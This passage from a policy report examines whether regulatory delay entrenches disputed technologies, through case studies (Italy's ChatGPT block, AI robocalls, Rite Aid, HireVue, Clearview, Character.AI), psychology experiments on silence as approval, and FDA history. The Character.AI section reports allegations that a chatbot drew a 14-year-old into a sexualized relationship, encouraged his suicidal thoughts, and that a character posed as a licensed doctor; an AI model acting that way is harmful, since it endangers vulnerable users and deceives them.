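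ChatGPT's return is what one would expect if usefulness drives acceptance, though it came back on the Garante's terms.

### AI voices in robocalls

On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully.

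The FCC's was the fastest final decision among these cases, and probably the easiest. The agency had to interpret one word in an old law and had no evidence from a company to examine. It had asked for public comments on AI calls two months before the Biden call. Hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice.

Enforcement was harder. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but under a different law, against falsifying caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025, and he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay the fine. That same month, the U.S. Supreme Court held that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a judge could now rule that an AI voice isn't "artificial".

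In 2026 the FCC still considers AI-voiced robocalls illegal without consent, and businesses widely use AI voices on calls that customers make or agree to. Scammers have also kept using them, and the FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors were using AI voices to pose as senior American officials. Legitimate companies can follow the FCC's ruling, but it can do little about callers nobody can find.

### Rite Aid's face recognition

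Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, began using face recognition in 2012 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared customers with a database of often poor-quality photographs and alerted staff to possible matches. According to the FTC, one person's database entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Because of false matches, staff followed and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods.

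Rite Aid stopped using its face recognition system in July 2020, when Reuters published an investigation of it. The FTC announced a settlement 41 months later, in December 2023. The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance and required the company to delete the photographs the system had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

The order was firm but came late. Press coverage had already ended the practice, and the FTC only kept it from returning. Rite Aid was also in bankruptcy, with large debts and opioid lawsuits, and had little reason to fight for a system it no longer used. It closed its last stores in October 2025.

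The FTC's Rite Aid order did not bind other retailers. Wegmans, a supermarket chain, confirmed in January 2026 that it was using face recognition in a small number of stores. A shop that uses the technology more carefully than Rite Aid did might be acting lawfully, and the FTC has never issued a general ban on its use in shops.

### HireVue drops a feature

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video and scores them automatically. Until 2020 the scores drew partly on applicants' facial movements. In November 2019 the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate. The FTC never announced a case, but HireVue disclosed in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

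HireVue gave two reasons for dropping its visual analysis. Its research had found that for most jobs the visual data added little to the prediction, about 0.25% on average, because software had become much better at analyzing what applicants said. Kevin Parker, its chief executive at the time, also said the feature wasn't worth the concern it caused. The complaint, bad press and a new Illinois law on AI video interviews presumably contributed to that concern. But the feature added so little that HireVue might have dropped it eventually anyway.

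HireVue still scores what applicants say in automated video interviews, and the dispute has moved to that scoring. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint for a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a HireVue interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf people and for speakers of some dialects. A prompt FTC order in 2020 would probably have addressed the analysis of faces, since EPIC's complaint concentrated on that, so it might have left the same product on the market.

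### Clearview's unpaid fines

European regulators decided fairly quickly after the joint complaint of May 2021 about Clearview's face-search database. Italy fined the company €20 million after about nine months, and Greece and France each fined it the same amount, after 14 and 17 months. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed a separate fine of €30.5 million in 2024. No authority has announced collecting any of this money.

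In May 2020, the ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois court under a state law that lets people sue companies that take their faceprints without consent. Clearview settled two years later. It agreed never to sell access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country, and to stop selling to police in Illinois for five years. The case took longer than the Italian fine, but a US court can enforce the settlement because Clearview's offices, customers and money are in the United States.

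Even in American courts, it was hard to get money from Clearview. The company couldn't afford to pay the people in a separate class action, whose photographs it had collected, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. They will receive more if Clearview's business grows.

European authorities have had more success with Clearview's customers. In February 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview, and a national police force can't ignore its own country's regulator. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so the rulings may have helped keep European police from openly buying searches. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, though, the rulings have not led Clearview to remove any European's photograph from its database.

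### Character.AI's limits on minors

Families acted before officials did in the dispute over Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI versions of fictional characters, celebrities and supposed therapists. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that one of its chatbots had drawn him into a sexualized relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Several states began investigating after that lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

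A year after the suit, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by 25 November 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, links the decision to several cases accusing the company of endangering children. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, told Bloomberg Government that he had never seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the families' lawsuits (Fortune, 2026).

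The states were slower. The Kentucky Attorney General sued on 8 January 2026, alleging that the company designed its characters, including some from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, to entice children. No other attorney general had sued by mid-October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), though Pennsylvania's medical board had brought an action over a character that posed as a licensed doctor. The states had been negotiating terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

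No court or regulator had ordered the limits on minors, so a new owner could lift them. The states also consider the limits incomplete. They work only if the company correctly identifies a user as a minor, and they don't cover a feature called Stories. Character.AI's records showed 2.1 million American accounts whose holders gave an age under 18, but the states think many other children passed as adults.

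### What caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI's accounts suggest that it would have lost a great deal of money even without the lawsuits, though the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits may therefore not be what destroyed it.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration, as reported by 404 Media. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so computing and wages alone cost at least $4 million a month more than it earned. According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company acknowledged in its filings that legal costs contributed,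 but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

The limits on minors don't seem to have caused a collapse in revenue either. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the limits took effect. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. Total revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, but the difference seems very unlikely to have covered the total loss of $8–9 million a month.

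Legal trouble probably hurt Character.AI most through its effect on investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from this one. Without the lawsuits, Character.AI might have raised enough to continue for another year or two, but it might not have, since its founders had left for Google in 2024 and much larger companies offered rival chatbots.

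Bankruptcy could even help the disputed product survive. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can often take a company's assets without the claims against it. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, summarizes a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy for this reason. Disney has since won a license to some of the technology for $20 million, but it isn't taking over the app.

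Another buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, won the app with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and plans to keep it running. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that no accounts of under-18s will go to the buyer. That covers only the minors the company knows about. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the draft sale contract had left out all nine conditions the states wanted. By December, 42 attorneys general had filed objections, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026 and could still impose conditions.

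### Speed, enforceability and outcome

The table measures speed from the complaint, lawsuit or event that started each dispute.

| Case | Speed | Enforceability | The practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days to the block, 21 months to the fine | OpenAI obeyed the block; a court annulled the fine | Available, with more notices and controls |
| AI voices in robocalls | 18 days | Good against known businesses, poor against swindlers | Illegal without consent, common with it |
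| Rite Aid's face recognition | 41 months | Strong, but for one company | Rite Aid has closed; other shops use the technology |
| HireVue's facial analysis | 14 months, with no ruling | None needed | Facial analysis gone, automated interviews continue |
| Clearview in Europe | 9 to 17 months for the first three fines | None so far against Clearview | Database still running; no acknowledged EU customers |
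| Clearview in Illinois | 24 months | Strong | No sales to most American businesses; police elsewhere still buy |
| Character.AI and minors | 12 months to the limits, with no ruling | None; an owner could lift the limits | Known minors can't chat freely; a buyer plans to keep the app |

The speed of a decision explains the least about whether it worked. Italy fined Clearview within nine months, with no result, while the FTC took 41 months over Rite Aid and got an order that held until the company closed. The quickest decisions, on ChatGPT and robocalls, changed what companies do, but regulators also had some means of enforcing both.

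### The selection problem

Regulators don't choose at random which disputes to decide, so decided cases may turn out differently from undecided ones for reasons unrelated to the decision. Consider a hypothetical regulator that receives 100 complaints. Forty concern weak products, 80% of which disappear within five years whatever the regulator does. The other 60 concern popular products, only 20% of which disappear. The regulator prefers easy cases, so it decides 30 of the complaints about weak products and 10 of those about popular ones.

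Of the 40 products the regulator ruled on, 26 (65%) disappear, compared with 18 (30%) of the 60 it left alone. Decisions have no effect in this example, yet they seem to more than double the chance of ending a practice. The real cases show signs of the same bias. The FCC's question depended on one word, and Rite Aid had abandoned its system years before the decision.

The bias can also run the other way. If regulators act mainly against the most stubborn companies, such as Clearview, regulatory decisions will look weaker than they are.

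The products differ too. A face-search database, a telephone voice and a companion chatbot have different customers and rivals, and a comparison of seven cases can't adjust for that. Comparisons within one product are more informative. Clearview's database was the same in Paris and Chicago, but the company ignored the French regulator and accepted limits in Illinois. The laws differed, and the Illinois terms were a negotiated settlement, but the most obvious difference is that an American court could punish disobedience. At HireVue, two parts of the software were subject to the same complaint, and the FTC was silent on both. The company dropped the part that added almost nothing to the software's predictions and kept the part that customers were paying for.

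### Enforceability or demand

Enforceability best explains whether a company changes its practices. OpenAI, Rite Aid and Clearview in Illinois all accepted terms from someone who could make refusal expensive. HireVue and Character.AI changed without an order, so one isn't always necessary, though Character.AI faced lawsuits that could have led to one.

Demand is the better explanation for whether the wider practice survives, which matters more for whether it becomes accepted. People still use ChatGPT in Italy, shops still scan faces, employers still let software score interviews, and police still buy Clearview's searches. Companion chatbots follow the same pattern. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that rival apps remain on sale with no federal duty to test for child safety, and that teenagers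 may move to the ones with the fewest safeguards.

This explanation risks becoming circular, because anyone can say afterward that whatever survived must have been in demand. It needs evidence from before the outcome, or at least separate from it. Such evidence includes Italians evading the block, HireVue's 0.25%, and the average of two hours a day that Character.AI's users spent on the app, according to its chief executive. But Character.AI also counts against demand as a full explanation, because teenagers plainly wanted to talk to its chatbots and the company still shut out the ones it could identify.

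This suggests that a prompt FTC decision on ChatGPT, one of the cases regulators left open, would probably have changed its terms rather than its popularity, much as Italy's order did. The same may be true of Meta's AI training in Europe, although the Irish regulator could have enforced a ban and users were not asking Meta to train on their posts. A timely ruling is most likely to end a practice when the company can't escape the regulator and its customers would hardly notice the loss, but few of the practices that worry people most meet the second condition.

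## Experiments and surveys on whether people read official silence as approval

The third link between an unanswered complaint and an accepted practice is that people take a regulator's silence as permission. In the case histories, for example, Tesla told a California agency that it had relied on the agency's "implicit approval", and lawyers' newsletters described the Irish regulator's cautious statement about Meta as agreement. But case histories can't show what people would have believed if the regulator had ruled, and a company in trouble has an obvious reason to say it took silence as approval.

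Experiments are better at testing this because researchers randomly assign the information each person receives. The most relevant ones deal with news headlines, university rules, smoking bans and a Supreme Court ruling, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork. Silence could also mislead people in two ways. Someone who knows about a complaint may conclude, after years without a ruling, that the regulator found nothing wrong. Someone unaware of any complaint may assume, as early as the day a product launches, that anything on sale has passed an official check.

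### Headlines without a warning

After the 2016 presidential election, Facebook began attaching warnings to news stories that fact-checkers had disputed. Fact-checkers could cover only a small share of false stories, so most carried no warning. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers would take a missing warning as a sign that a story was true.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 false and 12 true headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the other group, the warning lowered the average to 0.187, while false headlines without a warning averaged 0.229. The increase for headlines without a warning was tiny, but the sample was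 large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The second experiment used a much more noticeable red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines.

| What the group saw | Would share false headlines stamped "FALSE" | Would share false headlines with no stamp | Would share true headlines with no stamp |
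|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

Unstamped false headlines gained 6.4 percentage points when other headlines carried warnings. The gain disappeared when true headlines were stamped too, because a missing stamp could then only mean that nobody had checked. Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had been told that both unchecked and true headlines would be unstamped. Even so, 38.3% of them said afterward that they had taken unstamped headlines to be checked and verified.

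Not every experiment on warning labels has found this effect, and the participants only said what they would share. Where the effect did appear, people were more willing to share headlines without warnings only because other headlines had them. If it carries over to regulators, people will read more into a regulator's silence about one company when it occasionally acts against others than when it never acts. The FTC's order against Rite Aid might therefore have made face recognition in other shops look more acceptable.

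The effect could even outweigh the benefit of the warnings. In the second experiment, a stamp cut the sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. At those rates, warnings reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if fact-checkers stamp at least about a third of them. Regulators almost certainly rule on a much smaller share of disputed AI products. This is still a weak argument against ruling on a few, because an order can change a product, while a label can't change a headline. An order may also frighten rivals into complying.

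### When silence is real evidence

Reading something into silence can be reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues built a model using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and found that even a perfectly rational reader would trust a headline more if it had no warning. The size of the increase depends on how likely the reader thinks it is that somebody checked the headline.

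The same reasoning works for a regulator. Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager thinks there is an even chance that a product breaks the law. Once the regulator finishes examining a product, it bans it if it is unlawful and otherwise says nothing. Out of 100 such products, 50 are unlawful, and if the regulator has finished examining half of those, it has banned 25. The manager's product has not been banned, so it is one of the remaining 75, of which 50 (67%) are lawful. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

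| Chance that the regulator has finished examining the product | Chance that a product without a ban is lawful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

An open complaint belongs in the top row because the regulator hasn't finished examining it. If the manager knows that the Irish regulator took up to eight years over its Google complaints, she should learn almost nothing from three years of silence. She might learn a little from the absence of an interim measure, since regulators tend to save those for the most alarming cases. Treating an unfinished examination as a finished one is a mistake, and 38% of the people in the headline experiment did something close to that.

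### Assuming that products on sale have approval

Most users of an AI product don't know about any complaint, so their assumptions about products in general matter more. Dietary supplements are a useful comparison, because American companies have been able to sell most of them without FDA approval since 1994. Yet in a 2002 Harris Interactive poll, 59% of American adults believed a government agency had to approve supplements before sale, and 68% believed the government required labels to warn of side effects.

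The law had been in force for eight years by then, so open sale had evidently not corrected the mistake. But a single poll can't show whether the mistake became more common over those years, which is what the claim about delay requires. The poll is also old, and supplements look like medicines because they come as pills and pharmacies sell them near FDA-approved drugs. A chatbot doesn't resemble anything the government approves, so fewer people may assume that someone has checked it. That assumption is more likely where AI is part of a trusted service, such as a hospital's booking system or a benefits agency's website.

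If people do read a regulator's silence about an AI product as approval, the regulator fails by leaving that false belief in place. A ruling that the product broke the law would correct the belief, at least among people who heard about it.

### Judging things better because they exist

People may also come to favor a product without thinking about regulators. In 2009, the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall reported that people treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good, a tendency they called the existence bias. In one of their experiments, students preferred whichever degree requirement they believed their university already had.

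Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, adapted that experiment for 137 undergraduates. Some read that their major required 32 credit hours and that the university might raise this to 38. Others read that it required 38 and that the university might lower this to 32. A third group read about a new program with no existing rule. The students did not prefer the existing rule, so the experiment did not replicate the 2009 result, which came from a team that included one of these three researchers.

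The students did, however, require stronger reasons for switching to a new rule than for keeping the old one, averaging 6.36 versus 5.34 on a nine-point scale. The average was 5.56 when no rule existed yet, so people seem to raise their standard for change more than they lower it for the status quo. Across seven samples with 535 participants, the gap between the two standards averaged 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

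This is probably the most important of these findings for regulation, even though it has nothing to do with silence. Before launch, releasing a product is the change that needs justification, but once people use it, the change is banning it. A commissioner may therefore want stronger evidence to ban a chatbot in its fourth year than to keep it off the market in the first place, even if the harm is identical. A hospital committee deciding whether to remove a scheduling system may do the same. Both have more at stake and more training than the undergraduates did, so the gap may not be the same size for them.

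It is much less clear that a longer delay raises the bar further. In the experiment, a short description of the existing rule was enough, so a regulator that took six months might face nearly the same bar as one that took four years. However, the University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes follow-up research in which people judged things more favorably when they thought they had existed for longer. The researchers warned that longevity might lend legitimacy even to torture. But they were interested in the appeal of tradition, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years.

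According to *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), people who resist change favored common and long-standing things, while people who welcome change rated such things less favorably. Early users of AI presumably include many people who welcome change, so the fact that a product already exists may do more to win over later skeptics, whose acceptance a disputed product needs most.

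The evidence about technology specifically is thin. In 2022, Smiley and Fisher told about 400 people that aerogel, an obscure lightweight material, had been invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born. People who thought it was older than they were rated its effect on society more favorably, by 0.25 standard deviations. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the experiment with 396 people and found a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An experiment of that size would miss a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten, so Wu's result weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it.

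There is stronger evidence for a general preference for sticking with an earlier choice. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four decision scenarios from a well-known 1988 article and found the preference in three of them, including one about dividing a budget and one about investments. An organization that renews its AI contract every year makes a similar decision. The preference helps explain why customers stay, but it would apply equally to a product nobody had complained about.

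### Attitudes before and after a change

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, looked at real events instead of invented ones. Laurin's idea was that people start to see the good side of a change they expected when it actually takes effect. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the details of the three studies:

- **A ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect in 2014 and 50 in the following week. Those in the later survey were more positive about it.
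- **A ban on smoking in Ontario's parks and on restaurant patios.** Laurin surveyed 127 smokers two days before it took effect in 2015 and another 121 two days after. The later group recalled having smoked less in those places, as if the ban hardly affected them.
- **Donald Trump's first inauguration.** Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after the ceremony. After it, people whose opinion of Trump had improved outnumbered those whose opinion had worsened by nearly two to one.

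The water bottle samples are very small, and the smokers in the second survey were different people from those in the first, so the groups may have differed for other reasons. The Trump study is the most convincing, because opinions improved even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disliked his performance at the inauguration.

In all three cases, voters or officials had made a decision, so the studies show how people adjust to a decision, not to the lack of one. A product launch is similar in that it also turns an expectation into a fact overnight. But the changes in Laurin's studies appeared within days, so even the FCC's ruling on robocalls, which took 18 days, would have come too late to prevent similar changes. Nothing in the studies suggests that attitudes keep improving during a long investigation.

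The Ontario result also undermines a common argument against late action, that people have grown too fond of a product for a regulator to restrict it. Smokers began to accept an unwelcome ban almost immediately. Users of an AI product might do the same, in which case their anger in the week before an order would not reliably predict how they would feel a month later. But some programmers evaded Italy's block on ChatGPT, which suggests that regulators should not count on such acceptance.

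People's reactions also depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

### What a ruling tells people about one another

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied that ruling in more detail, distinguishing people's own opinions from perceived social norms, or what they believe others think. Before the decision, they gave more than 1,600 people an article predicting either that the Court would rule in favor of same-sex marriage or that it would not, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. People who read the favorable prediction perceived more public support for same-sex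 marriage and also became more supportive themselves.

Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the actual ruling in June 2015. Respondents perceived more public support after it, but their own opinions did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that both liberals and conservatives showed this pattern, and suggests that people may have trusted the Court to know which way public opinion was moving.

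This suggests that delay can do harm even if nobody misreads silence as approval. People learn from official rulings what their society considers acceptable, and they often act on that whatever they think privately. Without a ruling, they have to judge from what they see around them. If half of an office uses an AI tool to write performance reviews, a newcomer will probably conclude that this is normal, and won't know that a regulator has had a complaint about it for three years.

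The comparison has limits. The whole country heard about the marriage ruling, while a data protection decision about legal grounds for AI training may get a few paragraphs in the business pages. A ruling can also provoke resistance. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research in which anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had passed their own legislation. But in the 15 states that had not legalized same-sex marriage before the federal ruling, bias had been falling and rose afterward, according to Inverse. These are correlations, but they suggest that a ban could harden support for an AI product among people who see the regulator as a distant authority.

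### Wide use without public approval

Polls suggest that official silence has not persuaded the public to approve of AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Yet by OpenAI's count, weekly use of ChatGPT had grown ninefold in just over two years. By the four measures of acceptance set out at the start, AI was widely used but lacked public approval.

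Both sets of figures can be true. OpenAI counts users worldwide, while the polls covered only Americans. People can also find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still fear what the next generation of models will do. Others use AI because their employer expects it, or because their bank has replaced its telephone staff. Politicians are therefore mistaken to treat user numbers as a sign of consent.

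The polls are only modest evidence against the third link. People might be even more worried if regulators had ruled against several AI companies, and a person may believe both that ChatGPT is legal and that AI might end humanity. But the polls make it hard to argue that years without a ruling have reassured the public about AI as a whole.

### Lawyers, investors and buyers

A regulator's silence about one complaint probably affects public approval too little to measure. Suppose 5% of a product's users know about the complaint, and the silence raises approval among them by six percentage points, about as much as a missing stamp raised the sharing of false headlines. Approval among all users would rise by 0.3 points.

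Far fewer people interpret official silence as part of their job, but their decisions do more to entrench a product. A lawyer who advises a bank on AI will look for open complaints, and so will an investor or a careful purchasing manager. If the manager takes silence to mean that the product is safe, 10,000 employees may get it, and the organization may rebuild its routines around it. Unlike an individual's good opinion of a chatbot, each such decision makes the product harder to remove.

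Not all professionals read official silence as approval. The Cologne judges understood that the Irish regulator had not cleared Meta, and investors avoided Character.AI because of its legal troubles, even without a ruling. People whose job is to assess legal risk should be better at avoiding this mistake than online volunteers, and they have more to lose if they are wrong.

But professionals who know that silence isn't approval can still act as if it were, because delay makes a penalty cheaper. Suppose a company expects a 20% chance of a €10 million fine and can earn 10% a year on its money. If the fine would come in one year, the risk costs the company about €1.8 million in today's money. If it would come in five years, the risk costs about €1.2 million, a third less, and the company earns five years of revenue in the meantime. Its customers have even less reason to worry, since the company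 would pay the fine.

The third link therefore seems to depend less on a false belief than on a sensible calculation, at least for the people whose decisions entrench a product. Researchers could test this by asking purchasing managers to assess the same AI product, telling some that a complaint about it had been open for one month and others that it had been open for four years. They would then ask each manager whether the regulator had approved the product and whether the manager would buy it. If managers in the four-year group were more willing to buy but knew that the regulator had not approved the product, a notice that the case was still open would do little to change their behavior.

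## Older products that stayed on sale while the regulator waited

The disputes over AI are too recent to show what usually happens after regulators hold off for years, but two types of product in the United States have longer records. The FDA claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests for three decades before it tried to regulate them all, and it repeatedly postponed the deadline for e-cigarette makers to apply for approval. In both cases, the agency used its enforcement discretion to leave a whole class of products alone, rather than leaving one complaint unanswered. Sellers were still in much the same position as a company with a complaint pending against it, because they could continue without a ruling that they were entitled to.

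### Tests that laboratories make for themselves

A company that sells a blood-test kit to hospitals usually needs the FDA's permission first. A laboratory can also design, make and run a test on its own premises, and this is called a laboratory-developed test. A cancer center might do this to look for a mutation that no commercial kit detects.

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976. The agency believed this power covered laboratories' own tests, but generally didn't apply it to them. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the FDA rule that was supposed to end this forbearance, says the forbearance "developed as a matter of practice". The FDA first publicly asserted its authority over the tests in 1992. It announced plans to regulate them in 2010, published a draft policy in 2014 and shelved it two years later. A bill that would have settled the FDA's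 authority over the tests came close to passing in December 2022, but academic medical centers and pathologists lobbied against it and Congress left it out of a spending package.

Meanwhile the tests changed, a case of policy drift. The FDA said that by 2024 laboratories were using them on more people and relying more on complex instruments and software, and that the results more often guided critical medical decisions. Theranos, the blood-testing start-up whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, offered most of its tests as laboratory-developed tests. The FDA estimated that nearly 1,200 laboratories offered about 80,000 such tests and introduced roughly 10,000 more each year. Nobody knows how many there were in 1976, because laboratories didn't have to register them with the agency.

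The 2024 rule would have phased out the forbearance over four years. The FDA's main estimate was $3.5 billion a year in benefits from better tests, against $1.3 billion in costs. The ranges were wide, at $1.0–11.1 billion for benefits and $0.6–3.6 billion for costs, so the FDA couldn't exclude the possibility that the costs would exceed the benefits.

The rule largely spared tests already on the market, partly because patients relied on them. The FDA had not included this exemption in its proposal seven months earlier. Even if the rule had survived, older tests would have kept an advantage over identical new ones, as older hiring software does under the EU's AI Act. Each year the FDA delayed added thousands of tests to the exempt group.

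### Why the court struck down the rule

A laboratory trade association and a society of molecular pathologists sued over the rule. Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, five weeks before its first phase was due to begin.

Jordan relied mainly on the wording of the law. The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine, reagent or similar "article", which he took to mean a physical object. He considered a laboratory-developed test to be a service that trained staff perform, even though they use devices to do it. Congress had also passed a separate law on laboratory quality in 1988 and assigned a different agency to enforce it. None of this reasoning depends on how long the FDA waited, so if Jordan was right, the agency had no power to regulate these tests as devices in 1976 either.

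Jordan wrote that the FDA's position defied "longstanding industry practice", common sense and basic principles of statutory interpretation. The laboratories would probably have won without the point about industry practice, so the judgment is weak evidence that official tolerance becomes a legal right.

Delay may also have hurt the FDA in court. From 1984 until June 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule less than two months after the FDA finally acted. A regulation issued in 1995 would have been easier to defend, though it might still have lost, since Jordan thought the statute was clear. Even an early defeat would have been useful, because the FDA could have asked Congress for the authority it lacked while fewer laboratories had a reason to object.

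The FDA didn't appeal, and on 19 September 2025 it restored the old text of its regulations, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, a blood and biotherapies association, had joined others in opposing the rule because it feared the costs to laboratories and patients.

The record supports the second of the four links best. More people had something to lose, they organized, and the FDA itself decided to exempt what they already had. The first link is also present, though progress in genetics would have produced many new tests under almost any policy. On the third, laboratories did treat the FDA's inaction as normal, but they also argued from the start that the agency lacked authority, which is different from taking its inaction as consent. The fourth link fits only in outcome, because the court that confirmed the laboratories' freedom did so for reasons that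 mostly had nothing to do with the delay.

### What patients gained

The best evidence in favor of the FDA's forbearance comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when it didn't apply. The policy had never covered tests for declared public health emergencies, so when the government declared one in February 2020, laboratories that would normally have used their own tests needed authorization. The official test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a faulty component, and some hospital laboratories had their own tests but couldn't use them on patients until the FDA relaxed its policy on 29 February. The country lost several weeks of testing at the start of the pandemic.

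Prior review did find faults, however, and the FDA identified problems with the test's design or the evidence that it worked in 82 of the first 125 emergency authorization requests from laboratories. Patients with rare diseases probably gained most from the FDA's choice not to require review, because a kit maker has little reason to seek approval for a test that a few hundred people need. The case for leaving a widely used cancer test unreviewed was always weaker. The FDA tried to reflect this in its 2024 rule by making allowances for unmet medical needs.

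### E-cigarettes and the moving deadline

The FDA tried to act early on e-cigarettes by stopping shipments at the border from 2008, arguing that the products were unapproved drug-device combinations. In December 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could regulate e-cigarettes only as tobacco products unless sellers made medical claims.

The FDA therefore had to regulate e-cigarettes under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which covered cigarettes and three other types of product immediately but required a new rule for anything else. The FDA proposed one in 2014 and issued it in May 2016. Under this rule, any product that had not been on the market by 15 February 2007 needed authorization, which included almost every e-cigarette. A maker had to show that its product was "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both smokers who might quit and nonsmokers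 who might start.

Immediate enforcement would have taken products already on sale off the market, so the FDA gave their makers two years to apply and then let the products stay on sale for another year while it reviewed the applications. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that the FDA refused to make this period open-ended because of the risk to young people. The complaint comes from a new lawsuit against the FDA, so its account is partisan, but it documents each step.

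In May 2017 the FDA postponed the application deadline by three months, to November 2018. In August 2017, without asking for public comment, it moved the deadline for e-cigarettes to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as their review took. The commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, hoped that smokers would switch to less harmful sources of nicotine.

### Teenage vaping during the delay

The figures below come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, an annual federal survey of students.

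| Year | High-school students who had vaped in the past month | What the FDA did that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | Announced that it planned to regulate e-cigarettes |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Still had a proposed rule but no final one |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Issued the rule, with applications due in 2018 |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Moved the deadline to 2022 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Left the new deadline in place |
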